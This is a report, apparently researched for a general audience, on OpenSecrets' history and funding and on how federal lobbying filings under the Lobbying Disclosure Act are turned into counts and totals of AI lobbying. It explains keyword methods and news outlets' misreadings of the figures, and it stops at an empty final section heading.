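# OpenSecrets and the measurement of AI lobbying in Washington: history, data sources and methods

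## What is OpenSecrets, and where did it come from?

OpenSecrets is a nonprofit research organisation in Washington, D.C., that tracks money in American politics. Its staff collect the reports that candidates, political committees and lobbyists must file with the government. They remove errors and duplicates, standardise the names, sort donors and lobbying clients by industry, and publish the results on a public website. Two older groups merged to form the present organisation in June 2021. Its federal work goes back to 1983, and its lobbying figures go back to the late 1990s.

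Journalists quote OpenSecrets on AI lobbying largely because the official record consists of many separate filings. OpenSecrets' *2025 Annual Report* puts the number of organisations that reported federal lobbying in 2025 at 15,768, and a reporter who wants to know how many of them lobbied on AI needs the filings already sorted. OpenSecrets logged 19,500 media citations that year. Its *2024 Annual Report* gives about 39,000 for the election year, but the two reports label the tally differently, so a change in definition may explain part of the fall. Reporters also consult OpenSecrets on AI money in elections. In October 2026, for *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms*, the public radio programme Marketplace interviewed Brendan Glavin, OpenSecrets' director of insights, about the political action committees (PACs, funds that raise and spend money on elections) that AI executives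 have been financing.

### Who has to disclose what

Lobbying here means paid work to influence Congress or federal agencies. It is legal, and the law mainly requires people who do it for a living to disclose that publicly. In 1992, Senator Carl Levin said the purpose of disclosure was to tell the public "who is being paid how much to lobby whom on ...", a line that opens LobbyControl's *Origins, Evolution and Structure of the Lobbying Disclosure Act*. He was complaining that the 1946 law then in force did not do this. Congress replaced it with the Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) of 1995.

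The Act requires a lobbying firm to register with both the Senate and the House within 45 days of a client hiring it, according to the *Real-time Federal Lobbying Registrations Methodology* from Influence Explorer, a website of the Sunlight Foundation, a transparency group that has since closed. The firm registers on form LD-1 and then files quarterly reports on form LD-2. These reports name the individual lobbyists, the issues and bills they worked on, and the money involved, according to Influence Explorer's *Lobbying Methodology*.

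In this report, the **client** is the organisation on whose behalf somebody lobbies, and the **registrant** is whoever files the paperwork. An **outside lobbying firm** sells its services to many clients and files as the registrant for each. An **in-house lobbyist** is on the client's own staff, so the client is also the registrant.

An archived copy of the *Lobbying Database* of the Center for Responsive Politics, OpenSecrets' federal predecessor, includes two registrations from November 2014 that show the difference between a client and a registrant. ACT for NIH, a group seeking more money for medical research, appears as both. Total Military Management appears only as a client, and the registrant is a firm, Ariale Strategies. A large company often has its own lobbyists and also retains several firms, so it appears in several filings each quarter. Anyone counting the organisations that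 lobby on a subject therefore has to count distinct clients, after matching the different versions of each client's name that registrants use.

### From printed books to a lobbying database

Former senators Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, and Hugh Scott, a Pennsylvania Republican, founded the Center for Responsive Politics in 1983. Ballotpedia's *OpenSecrets* lists Peter Fenn and Ellen Miller as co-founders. Miller later co-founded the Sunlight Foundation, which became one of the Center's main funders.

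The Center began in print with a 1988 book that analysed spending in congressional elections from 1974 to 1986. According to the Center's short history in a welcome email, *Thank you for signing up for the OpenSecrets Newsletter*, the first *Open Secrets* followed in 1990, with 1,300 pages on what PACs gave in the 1988 congressional elections. Columbia Journalism Review's *OpenSecrets.org* (2011) compares the volume to the Manhattan telephone book and says it came out three or four times a year through the 1980s, which does not fit the Center's dates. The article also explains that so few reporters opened it because they had to find a library that held a copy or pay $150.

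The books were worth having because they sorted campaign contributions into categories. Sheila Krumholz, who joined in 1989 and worked on the first edition, describes the origin of this system in O'Reilly's *Going 2.0*, a chapter she wrote as the Center's executive director. Larry Makinson had devised it for contributions in Alaska, and came to the Center proposing to apply it to federal politicians. Readers could now see what the oil industry gave, for example, while the raw records only listed individual donations. The Center still had the system in 1996, when it launched a website with PAC profiles, a donor search and a funding breakdown for every member of Congress.

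Lobbying data came next. Krumholz dates it to 1997, but the earliest published results appeared in 1998, in *Lobbyists Spend $100M a Month*, an Associated Press story on CBS News. The story used a database that the news agency and the Center had built together, and it put lobbying spending in the first half of 1997 at $633 million. *The Price Of Persuasion* (1998), also on CBS News, gave $1.17 billion for the full year. Although the data go back to 1997, the series on the Center's website starts with 1998.

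*Influence Inc.* (1999), the Center's second annual lobbying study, gave the 1997 total as $1.26 billion, about $90 million more than the first total, which the Associated Press had reported. Late filings and corrections may account for the difference, though neither source explains it. At the time, the Senate's computerised records were open only to people who visited its records office, so very few readers could have checked either number.

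For years the Center charged for its detailed records, and by Krumholz's account it nearly launched a subscription-only site. Instead, on 14 April 2009, it made the data free for non-commercial use. It did so partly on principle and partly because chasing invoices was tedious. Another reason was that the Sunlight Foundation had announced it would fund only projects whose data were wholly and freely public, and Krumholz writes that losing Sunlight "could have been disastrous".

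### The state-level line and the merger

OpenSecrets' other predecessor, the National Institute on Money in State Politics, grew out of work funded by the MacArthur Foundation. In the early 1990s the foundation paid several regional groups to digitise the campaign finance reports that state candidates filed, mostly on paper, with fifty agencies. One of those efforts became the institute in 1999, based in Helena, Montana. Edwin Bender, a founding incorporator and later its executive director, recalls that the institute then built the first 50-state database of donors to legislative and statewide candidates, covering the 1999–2000 elections, and posted it at FollowTheMoney.org. The institute later added state lobbying reports and records of independent election spending.

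In July 2018 the institute absorbed the Campaign Finance Institute (CFI), a Washington research group also founded in 1999, according to *CFI's History*. CFI became a division led by its director, the political scientist Michael Malbin, and the institute dropped "State" from its name, according to the joint announcement on Election Law Blog. Malbin now sits on the OpenSecrets board.

The institute merged with the Center on 2 June 2021. The Center, the older of the two, contributed the web address and the federal data, including all the federal lobbying records, which are the relevant ones for counting federal AI lobbying. The institute contributed the state data. Krumholz stayed on as executive director and Bender became an adviser. The Hewlett Foundation, which had funded both groups, paid for the merger review and the integration.

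Combining the two sets of data has been slow. The press release, *Leading Money-in-Politics Data Nonprofits Merge to Form OpenSecrets* (2021), promised a new website later that year, whose benefits would include an integrated dataset. In its report for 2025, OpenSecrets was still describing a platform due in 2026 that would bring federal and state data together "for the first time".

### Money and staff since 2023

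Krumholz left in 2023 after 17 years in charge. The board named Hilary Braseth as her successor that December, and Braseth wrote in a November 2024 email to supporters, *Looking Ahead to 2025*, that she started in January 2024. When she took over, OpenSecrets was spending far more than it received. The figures below come from the tax returns reproduced in InfluenceWatch's *Center for Responsive Politics (Open Secrets)* for years up to 2023, and from OpenSecrets' annual reports for later years.

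| Year | Income | Expenses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 (before the merger) | $1.5m | $2.2m | −$0.7m |
| 2021 | $6.5m | $3.5m | +$3.0m |
| 2022 | $5.0m | $4.0m | +$1.0m |
| 2023 | $2.5m | $4.3m | −$1.8m |
| 2024 | $3.1m | $4.5m | −$1.4m |
| 2025 | $4.4m | $3.5m | +$0.9m |

Accounting explains some of that swing. A grant meant for several years can count as income in the year it arrives, and OpenSecrets notes that its 2024 income excludes money received earlier for use in 2024. But OpenSecrets was also under financial strain. Its surpluses in 2021 and 2022 totaled about $4 million, and it used up more than $3 million over the next two years.

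In the week of the November 2024 election, OpenSecrets laid off ten people, who made up about a third of its staff and included much of the research team, according to a Politico report cited by Common Dreams, a progressive news site. Braseth told supporters that donors had "opted to fund a partisan outcome rather than nonpartisan democratic infrastructure".

Daniel Schuman, who runs the American Governance Institute and has spent years lobbying for open government, made the same diagnosis a month later in The Bulwark's *Open-Government Nonprofits Are Dying Off Just When They’re Needed Most*. He noted that the Sunlight Foundation, which peaked at $9 million in donations and more than 40 staff in 2013, had closed by 2020, and that two other transparency groups had merged into a third. Schuman thinks groups that make government data usable and avoid advocacy, as he believes OpenSecrets does,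 raise money more easily, but the layoffs showed that even they were not safe. The closures he lists are facts, but he has an interest in the argument because he works in the field whose funding he wants restored.

The 2025 accounts look healthier. Foundations gave $2.78 million, individuals gave $826,000, and earned and miscellaneous income rose from $635,000 to $788,000. The tax filing shows slightly lower totals than the annual report, with income of $4.28 million and spending of $3.37 million. OpenSecrets hired seven people during the year, fewer than it had let go. One good year after two bad ones gives it little financial security, and it depends on staff to check names and industry codes. It plans to add AI to its systems late in 2026, including tools to help researchers collect and analyse data.

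### Can outsiders still get the data?

Outside users can still get OpenSecrets' data, but less freely than a decade ago. In 2015 the Sunlight Foundation's *Retiring TransparencyData* announced the end of a service that republished records from the two organizations that later merged to form OpenSecrets. It cited the bulk files that each now offered, along with each one's application programming interface (API), which lets other software request data automatically.

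OpenSecrets has since closed its API, at least to new users. It stopped accepting registrations in April 2025, according to a guide to research tools by the investigative group Bellingcat. SVCAF's *Comprehensive API Resources for AI-Driven Legislative Analysis* describes the public API as discontinued that month. It is unclear whether people who already had access keys lost them.

The status of the bulk files is even less clear. In February 2025, somebody posted about 2024 campaign finance data in *opensecrets open data*, a Google discussion group for users. The reply came two months later and pointed to a Stanford database instead. This is weak evidence of a lag, and it doesn't establish whether the lobbying files are affected.

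Meanwhile, OpenSecrets has expanded its paid services. It sells custom data extracts, including lobbying records, and in 2025 it launched OpenSecrets Pro, a membership with advanced filters, saved searches and downloads, which so far covers political donations. The organisation has partly returned to the subscription model it rejected in 2009. It first considered subscriptions because foundations wanted it to earn some of its own income, and its reason now is much the same.

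OpenSecrets takes its lobbying records from the Senate, which makes them public, so anyone can still check an AI lobbying count against the original records. Outsiders cannot easily rebuild the standardised client names and industry codes that OpenSecrets adds.

### Funders and the charge of bias

The largest donors since 2020 include the Carnegie Corporation of New York, Democracy Fund, the Hewlett Foundation, the Omidyar Network, the Open Society Foundations and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, along with smaller foundations such as Mertz Gilmore. The Center used to return donations from corporations and politicians, its communications director told Columbia Journalism Review in 2011.

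Conservatives have taken that list as a sign of the organisation's sympathies. InfluenceWatch, a conservative site that profiles nonprofits, classes OpenSecrets as an "electoral advocacy group" and describes several of its funders as left-of-center. In an older version of the profile, InfluenceWatch called it "self-claimed nonpartisan" and reported the complaint that the Center was helping to stifle the free speech of people who want to give. The Center has criticised the wider freedom to spend that followed *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling on independent election spending.

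OpenSecrets calls itself "a nonpartisan nonprofit producing original, independent reporting" in its entry on Find Your News, a directory of newsrooms. An organisation can be nonpartisan and still favour particular policies. A Democrat and a Republican founded OpenSecrets, and its annual reports cover the big spenders on both sides, but critics have a point about its policy leanings. In a passage on online political advertising in its 2025 report, OpenSecrets says there is a clear need for "greater transparency and stronger regulation", a position many conservatives reject. Such a leaning could well affect which industries the staff write about and how alarming their headlines sound. It is much less likely to affect a count of organisations in public filings, because sceptics can repeat the count from the Senate's records.

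## What do lobbying filings contain, and how do they become spending totals?

The Senate's records cover only people whom the LDA defines as lobbyists, and only when the money involved passes a threshold. OpenSecrets' totals therefore leave out lobbying that the registration rules don't require anyone to report.

### Who has to register

A person is a lobbyist for a client if the client pays them, they make more than one "lobbying contact", and lobbying takes up at least 20% of the time they spend working for that client over any three-month period (Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance*, 2025). A lobbying contact is a spoken or written message to a covered official about legislation, regulations, federal programmes and contracts, or a nomination that needs Senate approval (Straus, *The Lobbying Disclosure Act at 20*, Congressional Research Service,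 2015).

Covered officials include members of Congress and their staff, the president, the vice president, White House staff, top agency appointees, generals and admirals. Most career civil servants, even senior ones, are not covered, so a company that talks only to career engineers at a standards agency makes no lobbying contacts.

An example in the guidance shows how much work the definition can exclude. One lawyer at a firm spends 15% of her time for a client on lobbying and speaks to officials, while a colleague spends 25% of his time for the same client on lobbying but speaks to none. Neither counts as a lobbyist, so the firm does not have to register for that client, even if its income from the work exceeds the money threshold.

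That threshold is low. A lobbying firm is exempt for any client that pays it no more than $3,500 a quarter for lobbying. An organisation with in-house lobbyists is exempt if it spends no more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, including what it pays outside firms. Both amounts took effect on 1 January 2025, and the next inflation adjustment is due in January 2029, according to the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements* (2026). The 20% rule matters more for a large company, because a chief executive who sees a few senators each quarter is unlikely to reach it.

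### The two forms

Form LD-1 lists the registrant's name, the client's name and business, and the date the registration takes effect. The registrant names each employee it expects to lobby for the client and any job that person held as a covered official in the previous 20 years. It also chooses **general issue codes** for the broad subjects of the lobbying and describes the details in a free-text **specific issues field**.

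On LD-1, the registrant must also name any other organisation that contributes more than $5,000 a quarter and helps direct the work, and any foreign entity that owns at least 20% of the client or has a large role in controlling or financing it. The registrant must disclose lobbyists' convictions for crimes such as bribery and fraud. The form has no line for the client's fee.

The issue codes are three-letter labels from a fixed list of 79, which the Clerk of the House publishes. Tobacco, trucking and gambling each have their own code, but AI does not.

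The registrant then files a separate LD-2 for every registration each quarter. It is due on the 20th of the month after the quarter ends, or on the next working day if the 20th is not a working day.

| LD-2 lines | What the registrant enters |
|---|---|
| 8–11 | The year and quarter, and whether the report amends an earlier one, ends the registration or covers a quarter without lobbying |
| 12 | Income from the client (outside firms) |
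| 13–14 | Lobbying expenses and the accounting method (organisations with in-house lobbyists) |
| 15 | A general issue code |
| 16 | The specific issues under that code |
| 17 | The houses of Congress and federal agencies that the lobbyists contacted |
| 18 | The lobbyists who worked on that subject |
| 19 | Any foreign entity's interest in those issues |
| 20–29 | Changes to the registration, and convictions |

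Lines 15 to 19 repeat for each code, but the filing gives only one dollar amount, a good-faith estimate rounded to the nearest $10,000. A firm that earned $6,000 therefore reports $10,000. If the amount is below $5,000, the registrant reports only that it was under $5,000. This imprecision matters little for a big company's total but can be large relative to a small client's spending.

### What an AI filing shows

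Lewis-Burke Associates, a Washington lobbying firm, registered the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, as a client from 1 January 2025. The firm's *Lobbying Registration* (2025) lists the issue codes for science (SCI), budget (BUD) and defence (DEF). It names four lobbyists, two of them former paid interns in congressional offices. The specific issues it lists include basic AI research, the safety and responsible use of AI systems, graduate education and international standards.

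The form shows who is working for whom and roughly on what, but not the fee, the bills or the client's position on them. Lewis-Burke signed it on 15 April, 104 days after the registration took effect, so the firm either missed the 45-day deadline or was amending an earlier version.

The quarterly report is more specific. Lewis-Burke Associates' *Lobbying Report* (2025), which the firm signed on 15 July, appears to be for the same client, since it deals with AI throughout and lists the same four lobbyists plus one more. Under SCI it lists a House bill, the CREATE AI Act of 2025, as well as AI education, basic research and the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The lobbyists contacted both houses of Congress and the White House's science office about these subjects. Under DEF it lists the annual defence bill and support for basic AI research across the armed services,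 on which they contacted only Congress. The report omits the budget code that appeared in the registration. Registrants list what they expect to work on in an LD-1 and what they did work on in an LD-2, so the quarterly reports are better evidence of activity.

Even so, the filings leave out a lot. The firm describes its interest in the CREATE AI Act only as "All provisions". A scientific society presumably wants more support for research, but the form doesn't require filers to say whether they support or oppose a bill, or to name the officials they met. Text searches for a single term can also miss filings, because the list of issues in the registration always spells out "artificial intelligence", while the one in the quarterly report uses only "AI".

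In its in-house report for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported $1.56 million in expenses under the codes for the computer industry (CPI), science and defence. It entered nearly the same text under all three, covering export controls, procurement, energy, national security and the budgets of several agencies. It also listed the same seven lobbyists and the same three bodies (the House, the Senate and the White House Office) under each code, so readers cannot tell which lobbyists raised defence matters, or with which body.

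The American Association for Justice (2026), which represents trial lawyers, reported almost as much that quarter, $1.48 million. It lobbied on dozens of subjects, including AI, asbestos and college sports. Registrants don't divide the amount by issue, so the amount spent on AI is unknown.

### From filings to a total

One company's annual total can draw on dozens of reports. What is known about how OpenSecrets combines them comes partly from Dan Auble, a senior researcher there who has answered questions from users of its data, and partly from the Sunlight Foundation's documentation of the Center for Responsive Politics' records. That documentation covers data only up to 2009, so OpenSecrets may have changed some of the rules it describes since then.

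The official site, LDA.gov, lets the public search registrations, quarterly reports and lobbyists' political contributions, according to its page on *Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) Reports*. Its API supplies the filings as structured data. The Investigative Reporting Workshop (2021) used the Senate's API to collect every filing and added five million records to its own database. It is unclear whether OpenSecrets collects the records the same way. Each record in the Center's data kept the Senate's identification number, according to Sunlight Labs' *Federal Lobbying Data Schema*, so users could trace it to the original filing.

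#### Amended reports

Registrants often correct their reports, and adding up both the original and the corrected version counts the same work twice. OpenSecrets marks the current version with a field called "use". In *Lobbying Data (Bulk) vs Web*, a thread in OpenSecrets' user group, dshin (2018) added up the 1998 bulk records for the drug company Merck. The total was $5.79 million and 33 lobbyists, while the OpenSecrets website showed $5 million and 12 lobbyists.

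Auble replied that users should filter on "use" when counting lobbyists and on a second field, "ind", when adding up money. With both filters, the spending total matched the website. Someone who downloads the files and doesn't apply the filters could overstate a company's spending by 16%, as in Merck's case. Auble did not explain how OpenSecrets decides which version is current.

#### Names, parents and industries

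Client names appear in filings in many forms. *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), reproduces some as filed, including "WK Kellogg Co (FKA Kellogg Company)" and "Dentons US LLP on behalf of DeKalb County, Georgia". The second form arises when one lobbying firm subcontracts to another, and a careless analyst would count it as a separate organisation from DeKalb County. According to Influence Explorer, the Center standardised client names to match its campaign finance data. It is not established how much of that matching OpenSecrets does by software and how much by hand.

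Calculating totals for corporate groups takes a further step because a subsidiary with its own lobbyists generally registers separately from its parent. The Center recorded a parent for each client and gave each filing one of nine codes showing how the client was related to its parent and whether each filed for itself. For example, a manufacturer might file its own reports and own a bank that hires an outside lobbying firm. If the manufacturer's expenses already included the bank's fees, the Center left those fees out of the overall total. It still counted them under the bank's industry, and subtracted them from the manufacturer's figure to avoid counting them twice.

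OpenSecrets' data still had a field for the parent organisation in 2025. It is unclear who researches ownership or how quickly the field changes after a takeover.

OpenSecrets also gives each client a five-character industry code, such as H4300 for pharmaceuticals. The full list comes with the bulk files, as a staff member told users of *opensecrets open data* in December 2024. The code describes the client's business, not the subject of its lobbying, so a drug company that lobbies on AI is still coded under pharmaceuticals. An industry total for technology companies is therefore a poor measure of AI lobbying.

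#### Double counting

An organisation with in-house lobbyists must include its payments to outside firms in the expenses it reports, and the firms report the same payments as income. In the invented example below, a company spends $300,000 in one quarter on its own lobbyists and hires two firms.

| Filing (all amounts invented) | What the amount covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The company's own report | Its own lobbyists and both firms | $400,000 |
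| Firm A's report | Fees from the company | $60,000 |
| Firm B's report | Fees from the company | $40,000 |
| Sum of the three reports | Both firms' fees counted twice | $500,000 |

The company spent $400,000. If it had employed no lobbyists of its own, only the two firms would have filed, and the correct total would have been their combined $100,000. So the firms' reports should count towards spending only when the client doesn't file for itself.

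In January 2025, Bach (2025), in *Income vs Expenses*, asked the user group how to separate income from expenses. Auble said that OpenSecrets merges them into a single "Amount" field, and that a field called "isfirm" identifies reports by lobbying firms. OpenSecrets fills in that field mainly by checking whether the registrant and the client are different. The "ind" filter then removes money that would otherwise be counted twice. For an annual total, users add up four quarterly reports, or two half-yearly ones for years before 2008.

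An organisation names only its own staff on its LD-2, so its outside lobbyists appear only in the reports filed by their firms. The issues they worked on may also appear only there. Anyone counting the organisations that lobby on AI therefore needs the firms' reports, even though a spending total leaves them out.

### When a federal total includes state lobbying

Line 14 of the LD-2 allows three accounting methods. Under Method A, an organisation uses the LDA's definition of lobbying, which excludes state lobbying and "grassroots" campaigns that urge the public to contact officials. Methods B and C let certain nonprofits and businesses use the figures they already compile under tax law. The tax definitions include state and grassroots lobbying, and the guidance does not allow filers to subtract those amounts. A company fighting AI bills in several states could therefore report some of its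 state lobbying spending in a federal filing.

*All politics is local, but lobbying is federal and local* (*Business and Politics*, 2014) argues that this makes the data a faulty measure of spending on federal law. It names OpenSecrets as one user of the data and argues that the problem has also misled scholars who used the figures to study the effects of lobbying. The criticism is sound but incomplete. The LD-2 has no line that separates federal from state spending, but the tax definitions also cover fewer executive branch officials, which can reduce what an organisation reports.

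Readers can see which method a filer chose. Anthropic and the American Association for Justice both used Method A, so neither total should include state lobbying. It is unclear whether OpenSecrets adjusts or flags totals based on the other two methods.

### How accurate are the filings?

The data described so far depend on what registrants chose to report, so GAO checks a sample of reports every year. For the audit it published on 30 June 2026, it drew 101 quarterly reports at random from the 71,497 that registrants had filed for the year to June 2025. It left out reports with no activity or with less than $5,000 in income or expenses. GAO staff then interviewed the filers and reviewed their paperwork.

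| Item on the LD-2 | Estimated share of reports with full documentation |
|---|---|
| Income or expenses | 94% |
| General issue codes | 87% |
| Lobbied the Senate | 84% |
| Lobbied the House | 82% |
| Federal agencies lobbied | 81% |
| Individual lobbyists | 80% |

The margin of error is up to 10 percentage points, or 14 for agencies. The percentages for the Senate, the House and agencies cover only reports that listed those bodies. The law doesn't require lobbyists to keep supporting documents, so a missing document doesn't prove that an entry is false. The amounts are the most reliable entries. Among reports with documents to support the money, only about 2% were off by $10,000 or more. Information about past jobs is less reliable, as about 22% of reports may have failed to properly disclose a lobbyist's earlier government post.

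GAO gives no result for the specific issues field, the only place on the form where a registrant would write that it lobbied on AI. This is the most important gap for AI counts. There is also indirect evidence that some filers list too much. In earlier audits, GAO tested every code, agency and lobbyist on a report, including some that filers said were not relevant to that quarter. It now tests only the relevant ones, so listing extra codes does not lower the 87% figure for issue codes.

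GAO also does not look for lobbyists who never registered, or check whether those who did reported everything. Enforcement mostly involves pursuing late reports. By December 2025, the Senate and House offices had referred 12,391 missing reports from the past ten filing years to the US Attorney's Office, and lobbyists had resolved about 46% of those cases. Officials at that office reported no civil or criminal action against any lobbyist under the Act in 2025.

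## How does OpenSecrets identify AI lobbying, and what has it found?

AI lobbying is harder to find than tax lobbying because AI has no general issue code. In a guide to its database of lobbying registrations, the investigative newsroom ProPublica gives reporters two ways to find tax lobbying: search for "tax", or open the page for the taxation code. Only a search works for AI. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a review of filings from 2020 to 2025 for the advocacy group Public Citizen, found that filers pick a broader code and write AI into the specific issues field. OpenSecrets therefore relies on a **keyword search**, which counts a filing as AI lobbying if that field contains chosen words.

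### An earlier search, for climate lobbying

The technique predates the current interest in AI, and *Climate Change Lobby* (2009), a database from the Center for Public Integrity, another investigative newsroom, applied it to climate policy. Electronic filing became mandatory in 2008, so researchers could search a whole year's reports by keyword for the first time. They searched for "climate", "global warming", and the bill numbers and terms associated with the Climate Security Act, a Senate bill, and found more than 770 companies and organisations.

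The researchers then manually pulled the 2003 disclosure records for each of the 770 to see whether it had also lobbied on global warming that year, when the Senate voted on an earlier climate bill. They checked the 2003 records of energy companies that had since merged or changed names, because a company with a new name would otherwise look like a newcomer. To estimate spending, the Center for Public Integrity also coded every record by whether the client had hired the lobbyist for climate policy alone or for several issues.

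The researchers produced the 2003 figure by working backwards from the 2008 list, so they would generally have missed organisations that lobbied on climate in 2003 but had stopped by 2008. That makes the 2003 figure too low and overstates any growth since then. OpenSecrets can avoid this problem with AI because electronic filing covers every year it compares, so it can run the same search on each.

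### How the AI search works

OpenSecrets searched the quarterly disclosure forms for "AI" and "artificial intelligence", according to *AI Lobby Expands*, a 2024 article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI. It then counted the organisations with at least one matching report in the period. Each of these is an **AI client** and counts once, however many matching reports it has.

An organization counts as one AI client regardless of how many of its lobbying reports mention AI or how much it spends on lobbying. If a hospital group's own lobbyists and two outside firms each mention AI in their reports every quarter, the group has twelve matching reports in a year but is still one client. A small trade association that mentions AI in a single report is also one client. The American Medical Association, which spent $21.2 million on lobbying in 2023, probably only a small part of it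 on AI, and OpenAI, which spent $260,000, each count as one client too.

The phrase "artificial intelligence" is easy to search for because it rarely appears by accident. Searching for "AI" is much harder because those letters also occur inside ordinary words, so the results include filings about Medicaid, airports, retail and repairs. Searching only for capitals doesn't solve this, because some people type entirely in capitals and "USAID" contains "AI". The usual remedy is a **word boundary**, a rule that accepts "AI" only if no letter or digit comes directly before or after it.

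| Invented text in a filing | Search for the bare letters | Search with word boundaries | Is it about AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Medicaid payment rates" | Match | No match | No |
| "USAID funding" | Match | No match | No |
| "AI-enabled medical devices" | Match | Match | Yes |
| "GenAI and copyright" | Match | No match | Yes |
| "A.I. in hiring" | No match | No match | Yes |
| "AI/AN health programs" | Match | Match | No |

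Requiring word boundaries removes most of the false matches but also misses some real ones. It doesn't help with the last row. "AI/AN" is a common abbreviation in US health policy for American Indians and Alaska Natives, and excluding it requires a special rule or a person who reads the filing.

Another option is to leave the abbreviation "AI" out of the search. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) did this when it counted mentions of AI by members of Congress in the Congressional Record, the official account of debates. That may suit speeches, in which people tend to say the full phrase at least once, but it would work badly on lobbying reports because some, like Lewis-Burke's, use only "AI".

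### What OpenSecrets has not explained

It is unclear whether OpenSecrets uses word boundaries, but its results suggest that it does something similar. Of the 15,768 organisations that reported federal lobbying in 2025, it identified 774, or about 5%, as lobbying on AI. A search for the letters "ai" alone would have included every organisation that mentioned Medicaid or air travel, and the count would almost certainly have been in the thousands.

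It is also unclear whether anyone reads the matching filings to remove false positives, or whether OpenSecrets has added other search terms since 2024. A search for the two known terms would miss an organisation that writes only "machine learning" or "facial recognition", or one that gives a bill's number without its title. The climate researchers searched for bill numbers as well for this reason. Tanglis and O'Grady used a longer list of terms, including "A.I." and "large language model", and still warn that any search for specific phrases will undercount.

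OpenSecrets' data include a field for the parent organisation, but it is also unclear whether its AI counts use that field to combine related companies. Tanglis and O'Grady do combine some related companies, such as Google and the self-driving car company Waymo. Counting those two separately would give a higher total from the same filings.

### The published counts

OpenSecrets' figures have mostly reached the public through news stories, and the stories don't always make clear which months a figure covers. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, an Associated Press story from 2024, reported that 460 organisations lobbied on AI in 2023, up more than 190% from 2022, and that 462 had done so in 2024, before the year had ended. *AI Lobby Expands*, citing the technology site TechCrunch, put the number for the first half of 2024 at more than 550. Tech Edition's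 *AI companies increased federal lobbying in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty* (2025) gave the full-year figure for 2024 as 648, up from 458.

The 2025 count is less well sourced because it comes from a news aggregator's excerpt of an article, *Once a Niche Topic in Federal Lobbying, AI Is Now a Major Area of Focus*. The excerpt gives 774 organisations, up 423% since 2020, and more than 3,500 reports, up 505%.

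| Period | Organisations lobbying on AI | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 148 | Calculated from the 2025 count |
| 2022 | About 159 | Calculated from the 2023 count |
| 2023 | 460, later 458 | ABC News; Tech Edition |
| 2024, probably January to March | 462 | ABC News |
| 2024, January to June | More than 550 | *AI Lobby Expands* |
| 2024 | 648 | Tech Edition |
| 2025 | 774 | Aggregator's excerpt |

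The figures for 2020 and 2022 are calculated from the reported percentage increases. The 2025 count of 774 was 423% higher than the 2020 count, or 5.23 times as large, which puts the 2020 count at about 148. The 2023 count of 460 was 190% higher than the 2022 count, or 2.9 times as large, which puts the 2022 count at about 159. Since the reported increase was "over" 190%, the true number for 2022 is probably a little lower. The change in the 2023 count from 460 to 458 is too small to matter and could be due to corrected filings or merged client names.

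The number of AI clients barely changed between 2020 and 2022, then almost tripled in a year. Tanglis and O'Grady found the same flat period with their broader search. The obvious explanation is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. "The ChatGPT moment was real for a lot of folks," Joel Richard, who chairs the technology practice at the lobbying firm Invariant, told Bloomberg Government.

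Growth has slowed since then. The count rose by about 300 organisations (roughly 190%) in 2023, 190 (41%) in 2024 and 126 (19%) in 2025. The slowdown is hard to see in comparisons with 2020, because most of the 423% increase had happened by the end of 2024. It doesn't necessarily mean that interest in AI is fading, because each organisation is counted only once. If Microsoft doubled its AI lobbying, the number of AI clients would stay the same.

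The number of reports reflects a little of that extra activity. Reports rose 505% to about 3,500 in 2025, which implies around 580 in 2020. The average for each AI client rose from 3.9 to 4.5 over the same period. An organisation that mentions AI every quarter through one registrant produces four reports a year, so some clients must have had several registrants working on AI. Because the average didn't rise much, most of the increase in reports came from new clients.

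### How a 41% rise became 141%

Tech Edition, a technology news site, reported the change from 458 to 648 as "a remarkable 141% year-over-year increase". The correct figure is 41%. The new total is 141% of the old one, and the site reported that percentage as the increase.

The article's summary line then applied the same percentage to money, stating that AI companies had raised their federal lobbying *spending* by 141%. OpenSecrets had counted organisations, not dollars. The spending figures further down the article don't give 141% either. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI developer Cohere together spent $610,000 in 2023 and $2.71 million in 2024, an increase of 344%.

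The count covers anyone who mentioned AI to the federal government, including insurers, health care groups, universities and think tanks, most of which don't build AI systems. The headline's use of "AI companies" is therefore also wrong, and a reader could easily conclude that the United States has 648 AI companies with lobbyists in Washington.

### Part of a year against a whole one

The ABC News figure for 2024 probably covers only the first quarter. ABC reported that the number of organisations lobbying on AI "grew slightly" to 462 that year, which makes it sound as if the boom had ended. The story came out before the November election, so it can't have covered the full year, and the count for the first half was above 550. If 462 is a first-quarter count, about as many organisations lobbied on AI in those three months as in the whole of 2023.

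*AI Lobby Expands* made a milder version of the same comparison, between the first six months of 2024 and all of 2023, and reported growth of more than 20%. That figure understates the change, because more organisations would have joined the count by December.

Scaling up a part-year count also overstates the annual total, because most organisations that lobby on AI in the spring are still doing so in the autumn, and they count only once. Doubling the first-half count for 2024 gives at least 1,100, but the actual total was 648. By these figures, fewer than 100 organisations joined in the second half. A part-year count can be compared fairly only with the same months of the previous year, and the news stories don't give those numbers.

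The counts were again easy to misread in 2025. On 23 July the Financial Times reported that more than 500 organisations had lobbied the Trump administration and Congress on AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC*. This count was separate from OpenSecrets' and, given its date, could cover no more than about half of the year. OpenSecrets' full-year count rose from 648 in 2024, so the lower Financial Times figure doesn't show a fall.

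The publication date often shows that a figure covers only part of a year. Fourth-quarter reports aren't due until 20 January or shortly after. OpenSecrets published an article on AI lobbying on 4 January 2024, too early to have a complete set of reports for 2023.

For the same reason, a full count for 2026 can't exist before late January 2027, and OpenSecrets does not appear to have released a partial one. In the latest news, *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), describes a spike in major AI companies' lobbying spending in the third quarter of 2026. Those companies were already AI clients, so their extra spending would not change OpenSecrets' count.

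## How far can the AI lobbying numbers be trusted?

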